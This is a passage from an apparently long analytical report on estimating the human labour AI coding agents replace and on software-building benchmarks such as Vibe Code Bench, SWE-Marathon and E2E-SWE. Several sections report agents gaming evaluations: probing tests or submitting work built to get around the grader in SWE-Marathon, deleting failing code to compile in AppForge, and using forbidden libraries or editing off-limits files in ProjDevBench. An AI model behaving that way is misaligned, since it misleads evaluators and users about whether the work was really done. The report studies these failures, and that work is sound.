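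Three methods give different estimates for Stack Overflow. Jeff Atwood's headcount of three people for almost a year gives just under three person-years, and Pollack's typing calculation gives 0.4. Basic COCOMO gives 14 person-years, assuming the site's 2.3 megabytes of code average 40 characters per line, or about 57,500 lines in total.

The highest of these estimates is about 35 times the lowest. The headcount estimate is the most trustworthy because it is based on what the company did, although the team also spent time on support and moderation. COCOMO's estimate of 14 person-years is probably too high because the line count includes blank lines and page layout, and because the team was small and used modern tools.

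### Two weeks or 3.7 years for the same program

Estimates of how long a person would need to produce an AI's output depend heavily on the method used. In *MirrorCode*, a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI, an AI must reproduce existing programs without seeing their code. Claude Opus 4.7 almost perfectly reproduced one of them, gotree, a toolkit for biologists with more than 40 commands and about 16,000 lines of Go code. Epoch AI believes the same task would take a human engineer without AI between 2 and 17 weeks.

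Basic COCOMO estimates 2.4 × 16^1.05, or about 44 person-months, for an organic project of 16,000 lines of code. This is 3.7 person-years, or 191 weeks, which is 11 times the top of Epoch AI's range and 96 times the bottom.

Much of the gap exists because the two estimates are for different jobs. Epoch AI's engineer has a working program to imitate and tests to meet, so somebody else has already chosen the commands, the file formats and how to handle odd cases. The engineer also works alone. COCOMO's schedule formula, 2.5 × person-months^0.38, gives ten and a half months for a project like this, which implies a team of about four. That team would have to design the program, coordinate their work and write manuals.

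Better tools also account for some of it. Boehm's projects dated from the 1970s or earlier, and some were in assembly language, in which a programmer spells out each instruction to the processor. A Go programmer can use libraries for many jobs that those teams had to program themselves. Intermediate COCOMO gives a rough limit on how far favourable conditions can reduce the estimate. With all 15 ratings at their most favourable values, including expert staff and a very simple program, the estimate for an organic project of 16,000 lines is still 5.2 person-months, or about 23 weeks, so no combination of ratings brings it down to 17 weeks.

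The low end of Epoch AI's range, two weeks, may also be too low. To write 16,000 lines in that time, an engineer would have to produce 1,600 tested lines every working day, so the figure makes sense only if the engineer can do the job with far less code. Seventeen weeks requires about 190 lines a day, which is fast but believable for someone who knows exactly what the program must do. COCOMO's estimate works out to about 19 lines a day.

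The 2 to 17 weeks is the better estimate of how much human labour the AI's run replaced, because it covers the task the AI was given. The 3.7 person-years is closer to what a team might have spent designing and building such a toolkit in 1981. Neither is a record of the work gotree's developers did.

### Why line counts mislead for AI-written code

COCOMO uses the length of code as a proxy for the work needed to write it. People who write code by hand have a reason to keep it short, and Boehm's records showed how much work each thousand lines usually took. No comparable set of records links the length of AI-written code to the human effort it would have taken.

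AI versions of existing programs are often much shorter than the originals. Basic COCOMO estimates about 7.8 person-months for 3,068 lines written by human programmers, and about 2.8 for an AI's 1,173-line program with similar functions. By this measure the AI did just over a third of the work, although a user might notice no difference. The shorter program should count for at least as much if it is just as good, but for less if the AI saved lines by leaving out checks for rare errors, and the line count can't distinguish these cases.

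COCOMO can also overestimate labour. Demirer and colleagues found a 17.3-fold rise in lines of code but only a 30% rise in releases. If all those lines belonged to one organic project, the COCOMO estimate of labour would rise about 20-fold.

People sometimes run COCOMO on the code an agent produces in a day. For 16,000 lines, the estimate is 3.7 person-years whether or not the program works. But Boehm based the formula on finished projects, so its estimate for each line includes a share of the effort spent on design, manuals and testing the assembled system. Applying it to a day-old prototype credits the agent with work that nobody has done. Function points don't depend on the length of the code, because two programs with the same functions get the same count, but they would also give a fragile prototype full credit for each function it appears to have.

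### Asking language models to judge the effort

In a study of how much AI speeds up the engineers who build it, Epoch AI estimated engineering time without using line counts. The study covers OpenAI's coding agent Codex, not the 2021 model of the same name. Epoch AI examined the pull requests that 41 core contributors merged into the agent's public code between April 2025 and June 2026. Three language models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, estimated how long each change would have taken one experienced engineer who knew the code but had no AI tools.

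Epoch AI told the models to consider how difficult a change was, not just how long it was, and to leave out time spent in meetings or waiting for reviewers. It took the median of the three answers and divided those hours evenly among the days on which the contributor had saved work on that change. It then added up each contributor's hours for each day. If the estimate is right, a total of more than 24 hours means no engineer could have done the work by hand in a day.

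| Quarter | Contributor-days | Judged at 12 hours or more | Judged at 24 hours or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| July–September 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| October–December 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| January–March 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| April–June 2026 | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

The rise from 2% to 8% starts from only two of 101 contributor-days. The increase since the second half of 2025 is stronger evidence because each quarter includes hundreds of contributor-days.

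The three models ranked the changes in nearly the same order but disagreed about the hours. For a typical change, the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. This has a limited effect on the trend, because the same models scored every quarter, but it makes the individual percentages unreliable. If the true hours were double the median estimate, 25.1% of contributor-days in the last quarter would have exceeded 24 hours, instead of 8.2%. When the evaluation group METR tested a similar method, the models' predictions were within a factor of two to three of human estimates. Epoch AI does not claim the same accuracy, because its models saw only the changes and their descriptions, while METR's had full records of the agents' work.

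Dividing the hours by day may also introduce error. An engineer who works for a week, with or without AI, and saves the result once would appear to have done it all in a day. Epoch AI had no independent record of working hours to check this step against.

Even perfect estimates would overstate how much time the engineers saved, because without AI they would have built less or chosen a simpler design. Epoch AI therefore treats its results as an upper bound. For example, if an engineer uses AI to add a feature that would have taken 30 hours by hand but was worth only five hours of work, the judges would count 30 hours, even though the engineer would never have spent that long on it.

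### What seL4's 20 person-years covered

The seL4 project is one of the few whose builders published a detailed breakdown of their effort. seL4 is a microkernel, a very small operating system core, with 8,700 lines in the language C. Its developers used a proof checker, a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step is valid, to show that the C code always behaves as its specification requires. People usually quote the effort as 20 person-years, but the breakdown contains several other figures:

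| What the figure covers | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Writing the kernel, including a prototype in another language | 2.2 |
| Proof work specific to seL4 | 11 |
| All proof work, including research and reusable tools | 20 |
| Proof work the team would expect for a similar new kernel | 6 |

Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, estimates that seL4's design, documentation, code and proof took about 25 person-years in total. *benchmarking crimes meet formal verification* (2025) calls the common summary of 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for about 8,500 lines of code "quite incorrect". About nine of the 20 person-years went into research, proof tools and libraries that later projects could reuse.

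The breakdown also allows a check on COCOMO. With its constants for embedded projects, the formula gives 4.0 person-years for 8,700 lines, nearly twice the 2.2 the team spent writing the kernel. With the constants for organic projects it gives 1.9, which is closer, although an operating system kernel hardly fits that description.

In October 2026 Anthropic and the verification company Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checked proofs for 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) points out that such work used to take years of expert effort. The usual example is seL4, which took 20 person-years. Estimates of Claude's work based on seL4 vary widely depending on what is counted. Counting each library as one seL4 gives 2,460 person-years. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith's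 *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (2026), which is 900 times as many as seL4's, so counting each line equally gives about 18,000 person-years.

Neither calculation is sound, mainly because the proofs establish different things. The seL4 proof shows that the kernel does what its specification says for every possible input. The library proofs show that certain fuzz tests finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, which could be true even if the library always returned wrong answers. Fuzz tests are programs that normally feed a library many varied inputs to see whether it breaks. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the guarantees apply to 239 entry points, for inputs under 64 megabytes, on a mathematical model of one type of computer.

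The effort required also differs, because the seL4 team had to invent methods and build tools, while Claude could use proof tools that people had spent years developing. The length of a proof is also not a good measure of the human work it replaces. An expert would look for a short argument that covers many cases at once, while a model that writes quickly has less need to keep its proofs short.

A useful estimate would be how long experts would need to prove the same properties of the same libraries with today's tools. Theorem made this kind of estimate for an earlier, smaller project, *lf-lean*, in which AI models translated 1,276 statements from a logic textbook into the language of another proof checker and proved the translations correct. The models completed 97% of the statements without help. People then spent about two days on six very hard ones, and the models finished the rest. Theorem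 estimated that the full task would have taken people three months of work. Nobody did the task by hand to check, and Theorem has an incentive to report a large number, but the estimate is for the same task the models performed.

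## Building an application from a short description

An estimate of effort means little if the software doesn't work, so benchmark makers run the AI's software to check it. Vibe Code Bench, from Vals AI, gives the AI very little to start with. It is named after "vibe coding", in which people describe an application in ordinary language and leave all the code to an AI.

*Vibe Code Bench* (Tran, Nashold and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 descriptions of applications, and the published scores use 50 of them. Each description is less than a page long and covers a minimum viable product, the smallest version of an idea that people could use. The applications range from a habit tracker for one person to a tool for approving a company's purchases. GPT-5 drafted the descriptions and tests, and two product managers revised them, checking that every tested feature either appeared in the description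 or clearly followed from it.

### From a page of text to a running application

One description is for Zeeter, a small social network. Visitors can read public posts. Members sign up with a username, email address and password, write posts of up to 280 characters, and edit or delete their own. They can also follow each other, like posts, comment, search, sort the feed by "Newest" or "Trending", and open a notifications page. The description does not define "trending" or specify the page layout or how to store posts, so the model has to decide these itself.

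The model works in an isolated workspace with a command line and a web browser. It also has a ready-made database with a login system, a test version of Stripe's payment service, and a mail server that catches outgoing messages. Of the 100 applications, 28 need payments, email or both. According to Vals AI's *Vibe Code Bench* page, the model can work for up to five hours or 1,000 turns and cannot ask questions.

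The model also receives general instructions many times longer than the description. They specify the programming framework and the database, explain how to connect each service, and require the model to test the application before submitting it. Tran and colleagues prescribed the framework because the applications otherwise varied too much to evaluate consistently. According to the instructions, the start-up configuration "doesn't need to be production-ready". Someone who typed only the Zeeter page into a coding tool would give the AI less guidance than the benchmark does.

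### How a browser agent grades Zeeter

When the model has finished, the evaluation software starts the application in a fresh environment. If the application does not start, it fails all its tests. Otherwise a second AI agent opens it in a browser and works through a list of written steps, clicking, typing and looking at the screen as a visitor would. It marks each step as passed or failed. In the paper, this agent runs on Claude Sonnet 4.5. A conventional test script needs the exact name of each button, but a browser agent can find the button by looking, so the model can design the pages freely.

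Vals AI's website gives 20 to 60 tests per application, but the paper reports 964 tests for the 100 applications, an average of fewer than ten each. Zeeter has ten tests, with 80 steps in total. In one, the agent creates an account, writes a post and signs out. It then creates a second account, follows the first and checks that the post appears in the feed. Finally, it signs back in to the first account and looks for a notification about the new follower. Another test checks that Zeeter rejects a post of 281 letters and accepts one of 280.

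A test counts as passed if at least 90% of its steps succeed. An application's score is the share of its tests that pass, and a model's score is the average over the 50 applications. The 90% rule is stricter for short tests. Seven of Zeeter's ten tests have fewer than ten steps, so a single failed step fails the test. The other three have ten or eleven steps and can still pass with one failed step.

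The last step in each of those three tests checks something central to it: the notification about a new follower, the notifications about a like and a comment, or the trending order. A version of Zeeter with an always-empty notifications page and a "Trending" button that changed nothing could therefore pass all ten tests.

### Scores from March to November 2026

Tran and colleagues tested 16 models. GPT-5.3-Codex did best with 61.8%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 with 57.6%, and the weakest model scored 1.2%. When an application started but failed a test, the most common reason was a missing feature (46.7% of cases), followed by problems with sign-up, login or user roles (20.4%). Outside services made the work much harder. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71% on applications that needed neither email nor payments, but 30% on the seven that needed both.

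By 11 November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 93.77%, at a cost of about $22 per application. Vals AI had not changed the version of the benchmark, so the scores are comparable:

| Model | Score | Cost per application | Time per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.77% | $22.13 | 41 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 92.39% | $19.73 | 61 minutes |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 91.91% | $8.11 | 37 minutes |
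| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | 87.73% | $0.58 | 16 minutes |
| Muse Ember | 83.70% | $0.05 | 3 minutes |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 61.77% | $11.91 | 76 minutes |

The best model's failure rate fell from 38% to 6% in about eight months. Muse Ember now beats March's best model by 22 percentage points and costs five cents per application. Contamination could explain some of the gain, because Tran and colleagues published the models' work logs and finished applications, and later models may have been trained on them. Nobody has measured the size of this effect.

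The average also hides some bad results. Vals AI reports that even Claude Fable 5.2 scores poorly on a few applications, and that no model consistently passes every test. A customer who orders one application might get a bad one, and would have to try it to know.

### Does testing its own work help a model?

Tran and colleagues found that the more often a model opened its own application in the browser, the higher it tended to score. Across the 16 models, the correlation between browser use and score was 0.72, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. It was still 0.72 after they adjusted for how long each model worked. The number of edits a model made to its files was almost unrelated to its score, with a correlation of 0.09.

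Two closely related models show the same pattern. GPT-5.2 used the browser about 26 times per application and scored 53.5%, while GPT-5.2-Codex used it about nine times and scored 37.9%.

This correlation is suggestive, but it comes from only 16 models, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere between about 0.35 and 0.9. More capable models may also test more and write better code, without the testing causing the better code. Tran and colleagues came closest to testing this experimentally when they stopped three models from seeing images in a trial on 20 applications. GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored lower, but Claude Opus 4.6's score hardly changed. A direct test would have the same model build the same applications with and without a browser.

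### Why small gaps between models mean little

A browser agent's grade is a language model's judgment, so Tran and colleagues compared several evaluators on the same 18 finished applications, which had 1,401 steps in total. Four models judged every application, and two of the three human reviewers judged each one. Pairs of evaluators agreed on between 31.8% and 93.6% of the steps.

The low end of that range comes entirely from GPT-5.2, which agreed with the human reviewers on only 36.1% of steps on average, worse than a coin toss. Every pair without GPT-5.2 agreed on at least 83.7%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the evaluator that Tran and colleagues chose, agreed with the reviewers on 86.4% of steps, nearly as often as the reviewers agreed with each other (88.6% to 93.6%). The benchmark would have produced very different scores with GPT-5.2 as its evaluator.

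The evaluator still disagrees with a reviewer on about one step in seven, and its errors matter more as scores approach 100%. Suppose it wrongly fails one working step in 50, at random. A flawless application would then fail about 11% of its six-step tests and 20% of its eleven-step tests. Some of the 6% that Claude Fable 5.2 still loses may therefore be due to the evaluator's mistakes. The evaluator could also make the score too high by passing broken steps.

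Chance also affects what the models build. Tran and colleagues had three models build each of six applications five times, and separately had the evaluator grade the same finished versions five times. Most of the variation in scores came from the building. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the standard error, a measure of how far a result is likely to be off by chance, was 5 percentage points when the model rebuilt the applications and 3 when the evaluator regraded them. On the full benchmark of 50 applications, GPT-5.3-Codex's score had a standard error of 4.7 points.

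Claude Fable 5.2 leads Claude Sonnet 5.5 by 1.4 points, or about seven of the 473 tests, and a second run could easily reverse their order. The 32-point gap between Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex is far too large to be due to chance.

Grading errors could change the ranking if they affect some models more than others, and some errors may depend on how a model designs its pages. In February 2026, Vals AI gave the evaluator new tools for handling elements such as date pickers. Before that, a model that often used date pickers might have lost marks for applications that worked.

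### Copies of Slack, Stripe and Excel

Zeeter's tests never have two people acting at the same time, and its description requires that all the main tasks can run in one browser session. Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) set harder tasks in *SWE-Marathon*. Five of the 20 involve building copies of existing products: Slack, Excel, Stripe, the social network Mastodon and Amazon's file storage service S3. The paper estimates that each task would take an expert between 40 and 400 hours, so the longest is about a fifth of a person-year. Agents get between two and ten hours, without being told the limit.

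The Slack copy has to run on three servers that share their data. Messages in a channel must keep a single order, without gaps, even when people write through different servers at the same time. If the graders shut down one server without warning, the other two must keep working. The copy must also accept connections from IRC, an older chat system. Meeting these requirements is much closer to the work of turning a simple chat program into a product.

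Grading for the Slack copy has two stages. Scripts first run 143 tests, including three that crash a server, and then a browser agent tries to use the application. The final score is the lower of the two, so a copy has to pass both. In one attempt, the servers passed every scripted test, but the browser agent could not get past the registration window. The Stripe copy has no browser stage. Its test scripts use Stripe's own programming library, so the copy must work with software written for the real service.

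Desai and colleagues tested 13 combinations of model and scaffold, with five attempts at each task. No combination solved more than 30% of the tasks. In a recorded talk (AI Engineer, *SWE-Marathon*, 2026), Desai puts the best result at 26%, for Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code.

These figures combine the product copies with 15 other tasks, which include compilers and machine learning work. Desai and colleagues left for later their analysis of why the product copies failed. The scoring is also all-or-nothing, so a Slack copy that passed 142 of its 143 scripted tests would count as a failure.

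Long tasks also give agents time to look for shortcuts. Desai and colleagues found that 13.8% of attempts included some move towards cheating, such as looking for the solution or probing the tests, and 10.2% ended with a submission designed to get around the grader. None of the cheating they found earned a point, but they say they may have missed some. Desai works at Abundant, which builds training environments for AI companies and so has a commercial interest in tasks that current models fail.

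### Twelve business applications

The company Mercor extended SWE-Marathon in August 2026. Mercor sells evaluation data, so it benefits when a benchmark exposes models' weaknesses. *SWE-Marathon-Ext* (Chauhan, Varia and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models to copy parts of software that businesses subscribe to, such as the scheduling service Calendly and the online shop software Shopify. For each product, experts wrote a specification that details how other programs communicate with the product but leaves its internal design to the model.

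Hidden scripts, with 39 to 187 tests per task, provide half of the score. A browser agent provides the other half. Unlike SWE-Marathon, the extension gives partial credit, so its best score of 74% is not comparable with SWE-Marathon's 26%. All eight models also have scores on Vibe Code Bench:

| Model | Vibe Code Bench | SWE-Marathon-Ext |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 80.5% | 74% |
| GPT-5.5 | 69.9% | 73% |
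| Grok 4.5 | 69.0% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 82.7% | 65% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 48.7% | 42% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.0% | 34% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 77.1% | 28% |
| GLM-5.2 | 64.0% | 27% |

GPT-5.6 Luna is three points behind GPT-5.6 Sol on Vibe Code Bench, but 46 points behind on Mercor's tasks. The two benchmarks use different scaffolds, which may account for part of the difference. Even so, a good score on small applications is a poor guide to how a model will do on larger ones. The newest models, including Claude Fable 5.2, are not among the eight models, so 74% is probably below what AI can do now.

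The models made many mistakes that would matter to a business. In 16 of 24 attempts at Calendly, two people could book the same slot, and in 22 of 24 attempts at Shopify, two customers could buy the last item in stock. This happens when two requests arrive almost together and each checks that the slot is free before the other has saved its booking, so both bookings go through. The usual fix is for the database to lock the slot or reject the second booking. A test like the tennis club's, which makes one booking after another, would not reveal the fault.

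In 18 of 24 attempts, the Calendly copy also offered appointments during the hour that clocks skip in spring. Users could open other people's private workspaces in 18 of 24 copies of the design tool Figma. Across all products, the models passed 79% of tests of login features, 50% of those with simultaneous requests and 43% of those that depended on dates and times.

Chauhan and colleagues argue that models build the ordinary parts of a product well but fail at the difficult part that makes it useful. For Shopify, they compare a score of 72% on basic functions with 8% on simultaneous purchases. This exaggerates the gap, because they chose the groups of tests with the best and worst results for each product. Some gap would appear even if all the groups were equally hard. The counts of double bookings and oversold items do not have this problem.

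The two kinds of grading also caught different faults. GPT-5.5's copies of HubSpot, which keeps records of a company's customers, passed about 85% of the scripted tests but only 14% of the browser agent's. Much of the program worked, but users could not reach it from the screen. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes made the opposite mistake, building pages that appeared to save a change when the program underneath had saved it wrongly or not at all.

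### Android applications that crash

*AppForge* (Ran, Cao and colleagues, 2025) has 101 tasks based on real Android applications. Its descriptions are less open-ended than those of Vibe Code Bench. They include the test steps in words and the internal names of buttons, which the scripted tests need to find the buttons. After these tests, a program called a fuzzer feeds the application unexpected inputs to check whether it crashes.

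GPT-5 did best, with 15 of its 101 applications passing all their tests on the first try and 19 passing after it had a chance to correct compilation errors. Ran and colleagues report that more than half of the applications that worked correctly still crashed at some point. GPT-4.1 often dealt with compilation errors by deleting the code that caused them. The share of its applications that compiled rose from 7% to 74%, but still only one of the 101 worked.

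These scores are out of date. GPT-5 scores 20% on Vibe Code Bench, where the best models now exceed 90%, and recent models would probably do much better on the Android tasks too. The crash results are still relevant to grading, because they show that an application can pass every functional test and still be unreliable.

### How much production work the graders check

A score above 90% on Vibe Code Bench is good evidence that a model can usually turn a short description into a working prototype of a web application. It is much weaker evidence about production software, because Tran and colleagues did not assess security or code quality. For example, a browser agent that signs in with the right password would not detect a fault like the one in Slawk's password guard.

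The two sets of product copies cover more of what paying users need, but they leave out most of the work of running and maintaining a product:

| Production work | Vibe Code Bench | SWE-Marathon's product copies | SWE-Marathon-Ext |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main functions work for one person at a time | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Users see and change only what they should | Sign-in and user roles | Yes | Yes |
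| The program rejects invalid input | A few cases | Yes | Yes |
| Simultaneous changes do not conflict | No | Yes | Yes |
| The service survives a failure | No | In the Slack copy | Background jobs in one product |
| Monitoring, data migration and customer support | No | No | No |

All three also test only the first version. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) gives an agent a series of large requests, each with a budget of several hours. The agent starts each new request from the code it wrote for the previous ones.

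## Building a code repository from a full specification

In some benchmarks, including E2E-SWE, the AI starts with an empty folder and a specification many pages long, and must build an installable project. The specification covers details that Zeeter's one-page description leaves to the model, such as what "trending" means. Hidden tests then grade the project. Most of the projects are command-line tools or libraries, so ordinary test scripts can grade them without a browser agent.

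### What the text must settle

One task in Zero2Repo shows how exact the specification has to be. The AI must build Tomlparse, a Python library that reads settings files in the TOML format. If a file contains the line "price = 0.1", Python normally stores 0.1 as a binary number that is very close to a tenth but not equal to it, which can cause errors in accounting software. The library must therefore let its user supply a function that stores such numbers in another way.

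Yang and colleagues describe this feature in two documents. The requirements document covers its behaviour. The converter receives the characters exactly as they appear in the file, and it never receives whole numbers. The interface contract covers how other programs use the feature, including the names of the function (`loads`) and the option (`parse_float`) and the type of error to report. If the converter returns a list, the library must report a ValueError, Python's general error for an unsuitable value, rather than the special error for a badly written TOML file.

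A sensible programmer could have chosen either error, so a test that accepts only one is fair only if the specification names it. Similarly, the specification must include the option's name, because a test that uses `parse_float` will fail a good library that calls the option something else.

The specification should not describe how the library does its work. If a hidden test directly called an internal helper function from the original library, such as one for reading numbers, it would fail every version that divided the work differently. Naming the helper in the specification would make the test fair, but the AI would then be implementing someone else's design rather than creating its own.

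Ding and colleagues call a task solvable if its text covers every behaviour the tests check and if any program that behaves as described can pass, however its code is organised. Some benchmarks avoid describing every behaviour in text by giving the AI a running program to copy. *ICAE-Bench* leaves some requirements out of the text and lets the agent discover them by asking questions.

### From function signatures to a single document

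Early benchmarks avoided much of this difficulty by supplying part of the design. *Prompting Large Language Models to Tackle the Full Software Development Lifecycle* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested each stage of development separately on 22 small projects, typically a few hundred lines long. For the coding stage of this benchmark, usually called DevBench, the model received the requirements, diagrams of the program's parts and a list of its files. This kept a model's design mistakes from affecting its coding score, but it also meant the model never had to write code from its own design. The best model, GPT-4-Turbo, scored less than 10% on coding.

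For *Commit0*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2024) took 54 Python libraries, deleted the internal helper functions, and reduced the functions meant for users to their signatures, which give a function's name and the inputs it accepts. The agent received the library's documentation and could run the grading tests without limit.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 6% of the tests when it wrote the code without feedback, and an agent in the OpenHands scaffold passed 15%. No agent completed a library. Adding the opening pages of the documentation to the request made the results worse. Zhao and colleagues suspected this was because most of the text was irrelevant to the file the model was writing.

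These scores are now out of date. Wizwand's *software engineering*, a web page that collects benchmark results, lists a score of 88.2 on the 16 easier libraries. The OpenHands scaffold passed 43% of the tests on those libraries in 2024, though the two results may have used different settings. OpenHands, the scaffold's developer, still used Commit0 in January 2026 as its test of building from scratch.

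*NL2Repo-Bench* (2025) removed the skeleton and the visible tests. The agent gets an empty folder and one document of about 18,800 tokens (words or pieces of words), and must build one of 104 Python libraries. The document still gives much of the structure, including the expected folders and the signatures of the functions that the tests use. The annotators had to include these details because the benchmark grades the agent's work with the original project's tests, which use the original names.

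At the end of 2025, the best agent passed 40% of the tests, and no agent completed more than five libraries. Some failures had little to do with programming. In 84.5% of the tasks, GPT-5 did not signal that it was done, often because it had stopped to ask whether it should continue and nobody was there to answer.

### Telling bad tasks from weak models

Newer models should have raised these scores sharply. But when Ding and colleagues ran 13 models from 2026 on NL2Repo-Bench, the best completed only 22.1% of the libraries. The same models mostly did far better on E2E-SWE, although its original projects are larger:

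| Model | E2E-SWE | NL2Repo-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 67.7% | 22.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 65.3% | 19.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.2% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 51.9% | 13.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 42.3% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 36.7% | 8.7% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 11.7% | 8.7% |

GPT-5.6 Sol is 50 points ahead of Gemini 3.6 Flash on E2E-SWE but one point behind it on NL2Repo-Bench. If NL2Repo-Bench were just harder, the stronger model should still lead. Scores on NL2Repo-Bench cluster near 10%, which suggests that only a small share of its tasks can be solved from the text, as Ding and colleagues suspect. The comparison favours their own benchmark, and they ran each model only once on NL2Repo-Bench, but a 50-point difference is unlikely to disappear by chance.

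E2E-SWE has 186 tasks in 11 languages, with just over half in Python. Its engineers wrote new tests that use each program only as an outside user would. Language models then reviewed every task. One reviewer saw the tests and the original project but not the specification, and checked that the tests did not depend on how the code was organised. Another saw the tests and the specification but not the original project, so it could not use the original code to fill gaps in the specification. Finally, agents attempted the task, and a reviewer decided whether the model or the task caused each failure. *TestSuiteBench* (2026) uses a similar method to repair the specifications of 165 applications.

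To find out how many faults remained in the tasks, Ding and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 examine the failures in 744 attempts by four models. It attributed at least one failure to the task in 29 attempts. Ignoring those failures would have turned 16 attempts, or 2.2%, into passes. Claude Opus 5 was one of the four models, and it may have missed some faults. But a faulty task affects every model, so faults are unlikely to be the main reason that the 13 models' scores range from 11.7% to 67.7%. Those models do not include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, so the best current score is probably higher.

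Agents building from a full specification have no existing code to explore, so they plan early. For 11 of the 13 models, the longest stretch of reasoning typically came within the first 12 turns, although attempts ran to dozens or hundreds of turns. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 scored higher with each increase in reasoning effort, except that Opus 4.8 gained nothing further from the highest setting.

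### Near misses under all-or-nothing grading

Like E2E-SWE, Zero2Repo counts a task as solved only if every hidden test passes. This rule is harder to meet when a task has more tests, and the median task has 38 in E2E-SWE and 320 in Zero2Repo. An agent that passed each test with 99% probability, independently of the others, would solve 68% of tasks with 38 tests but only 4% of tasks with 320. The difference is smaller in practice because real failures tend to cluster, as one mistake can break several tests.

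Zero2Repo has 17 tasks in six languages. The agent must deliver each project in the usual form for its language, including the package settings and any files that must be built. The grader does not install anything or supply missing parts. To check that the tests were strict enough, Yang and colleagues ran them on deliberately broken versions of each program, which had to fail.

Among the 18 combinations of model and scaffold tested, GPT-6 Astra solved the most tasks with 15, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 14. The two weakest combinations solved one task each. Cost had little to do with how many tasks a combination solved. GPT-6 Astra's run cost about $81 and Claude Opus 5.5's about $196, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved seven tasks for $3.36.

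Of 306 attempts, 172 failed, in very different ways:

| Outcome of the failed attempt | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Passed at least 99% of the tests | 23 |
| Passed 90% to 99% | 72 |
| Passed less than 90% | 26 |
| Never received a complete grade | 51 |

Most of the 51 ungraded attempts reached the two-hour limit or ended without a submission. GPT-6 Astra came close to passing in both of its failures, with 505 of 507 tests passed for a library that reads YAML, another settings format, and 308 of 320 for a navigation program. No combination solved the navigation task, but the best attempt passed 316 of the 320 tests.

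If a library fails only a few tests, its usefulness depends on which ones. A YAML library that mishandles two rare cases would still be useful to most people, but a data-signing library that accepts one kind of forged signature would be dangerous. Ding and colleagues give no partial credit for this reason, and because the percentage of tests passed depends on how finely the test writers divided each function into separate tests.

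Yang and colleagues argue that agents could find these gaps before submitting, since the specification states the behaviour that the tests check. This may not be easy. *TestSuiteBench* evaluated six coding agents and found that they could build applications from specifications but could not write adequate tests for the same specifications.

### Rules that tests cannot check

Some requirements have no effect on what a program does, so tests that run the program can't check them. A university course may forbid students to use a ready-made library because the point of the assignment is to write one. *ProjDevBench* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses code review as well as tests. It gives agents 20 assignments, mostly in C++, from a website that grades computer science students' work. Judging by how the scores average out, only five assignments start from nothing, and the agent receives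 part of the code in the other 15.

Tests determine 80% of the score. They also enforce limits on time and memory, and 14% of all submissions failed because they were too slow. The review, done partly by a language model, determines the other 20%. It caught agents that used forbidden libraries, changed files marked as off limits, or saved their work locally without sending it to the shared repository. The model agreed with human reviewers 85% of the time on whether a submission broke a rule.

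GPT-5 in the Codex scaffold scored highest, at 77.85 out of 100. Only 27% of the 1,768 submissions passed, but agents could submit between 2 and 18 times per assignment, so this figure includes early drafts. The models date from 2025, and newer ones would probably score higher.

Combining the test and review scores lets a model make up for broken code by following instructions. On the five assignments that start from scratch, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Codex scored 32 out of 100 on the tests and 83 on the review, for a combined score of 42. Most of that work would have scored zero under all-or-nothing grading.

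### Why a new language reduces the use of remembered code

Public repositories contain a lot of Python and C code for reading ZIP files, so a model asked to write a ZIP reader in either language could reproduce one from memory. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this in *SWE-AGI* by having agents build 22 systems in MoonBit, a language so new that little public code exists in it.

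The tasks follow published standards, such as the official rules for web addresses, ZIP files and HTML pages. Standards suit this purpose because many organisations have to write compatible programs from them. They therefore define what a valid file means but mostly leave programmers to choose how to write the code. Agents also received fixed function signatures and 10% of the tests. They could submit repeatedly and learned each time whether their code passed the hidden tests.

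The new language keeps a model from copying text, but the model can still remember how a ZIP reader works, including the order in which to read the parts of the file, and express that in MoonBit. The language also affects how hard the tasks are, because the agent has to learn unfamiliar rules but the compiler catches many mistakes before the program runs. If someone set the same tasks in Python, unfamiliarity with MoonBit would account for part of any difference in scores. The protection against copying will weaken if later models are trained on the agents' solutions, which Zhang and colleagues planned to publish.

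In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex solved 19 of the 22 tasks and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 15. GPT-5.3-Codex completed all 14 easy and medium tasks and five of the eight hard ones. Claude Opus 4.6 solved two of the three tasks that GPT-5.3-Codex missed. The only task neither model solved was based on the JavaScript standard. An older model, GPT-5.2-Codex, worked on that task for 42 hours, wrote over 33,000 lines and passed 97.7% of the tests.

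On the hard tasks, reading code made up between 41% and 65% of the four leading models' recorded actions, and writing code made up between 13% and 25%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty in a large program is keeping track of existing code.

### Specifications that a computer can check

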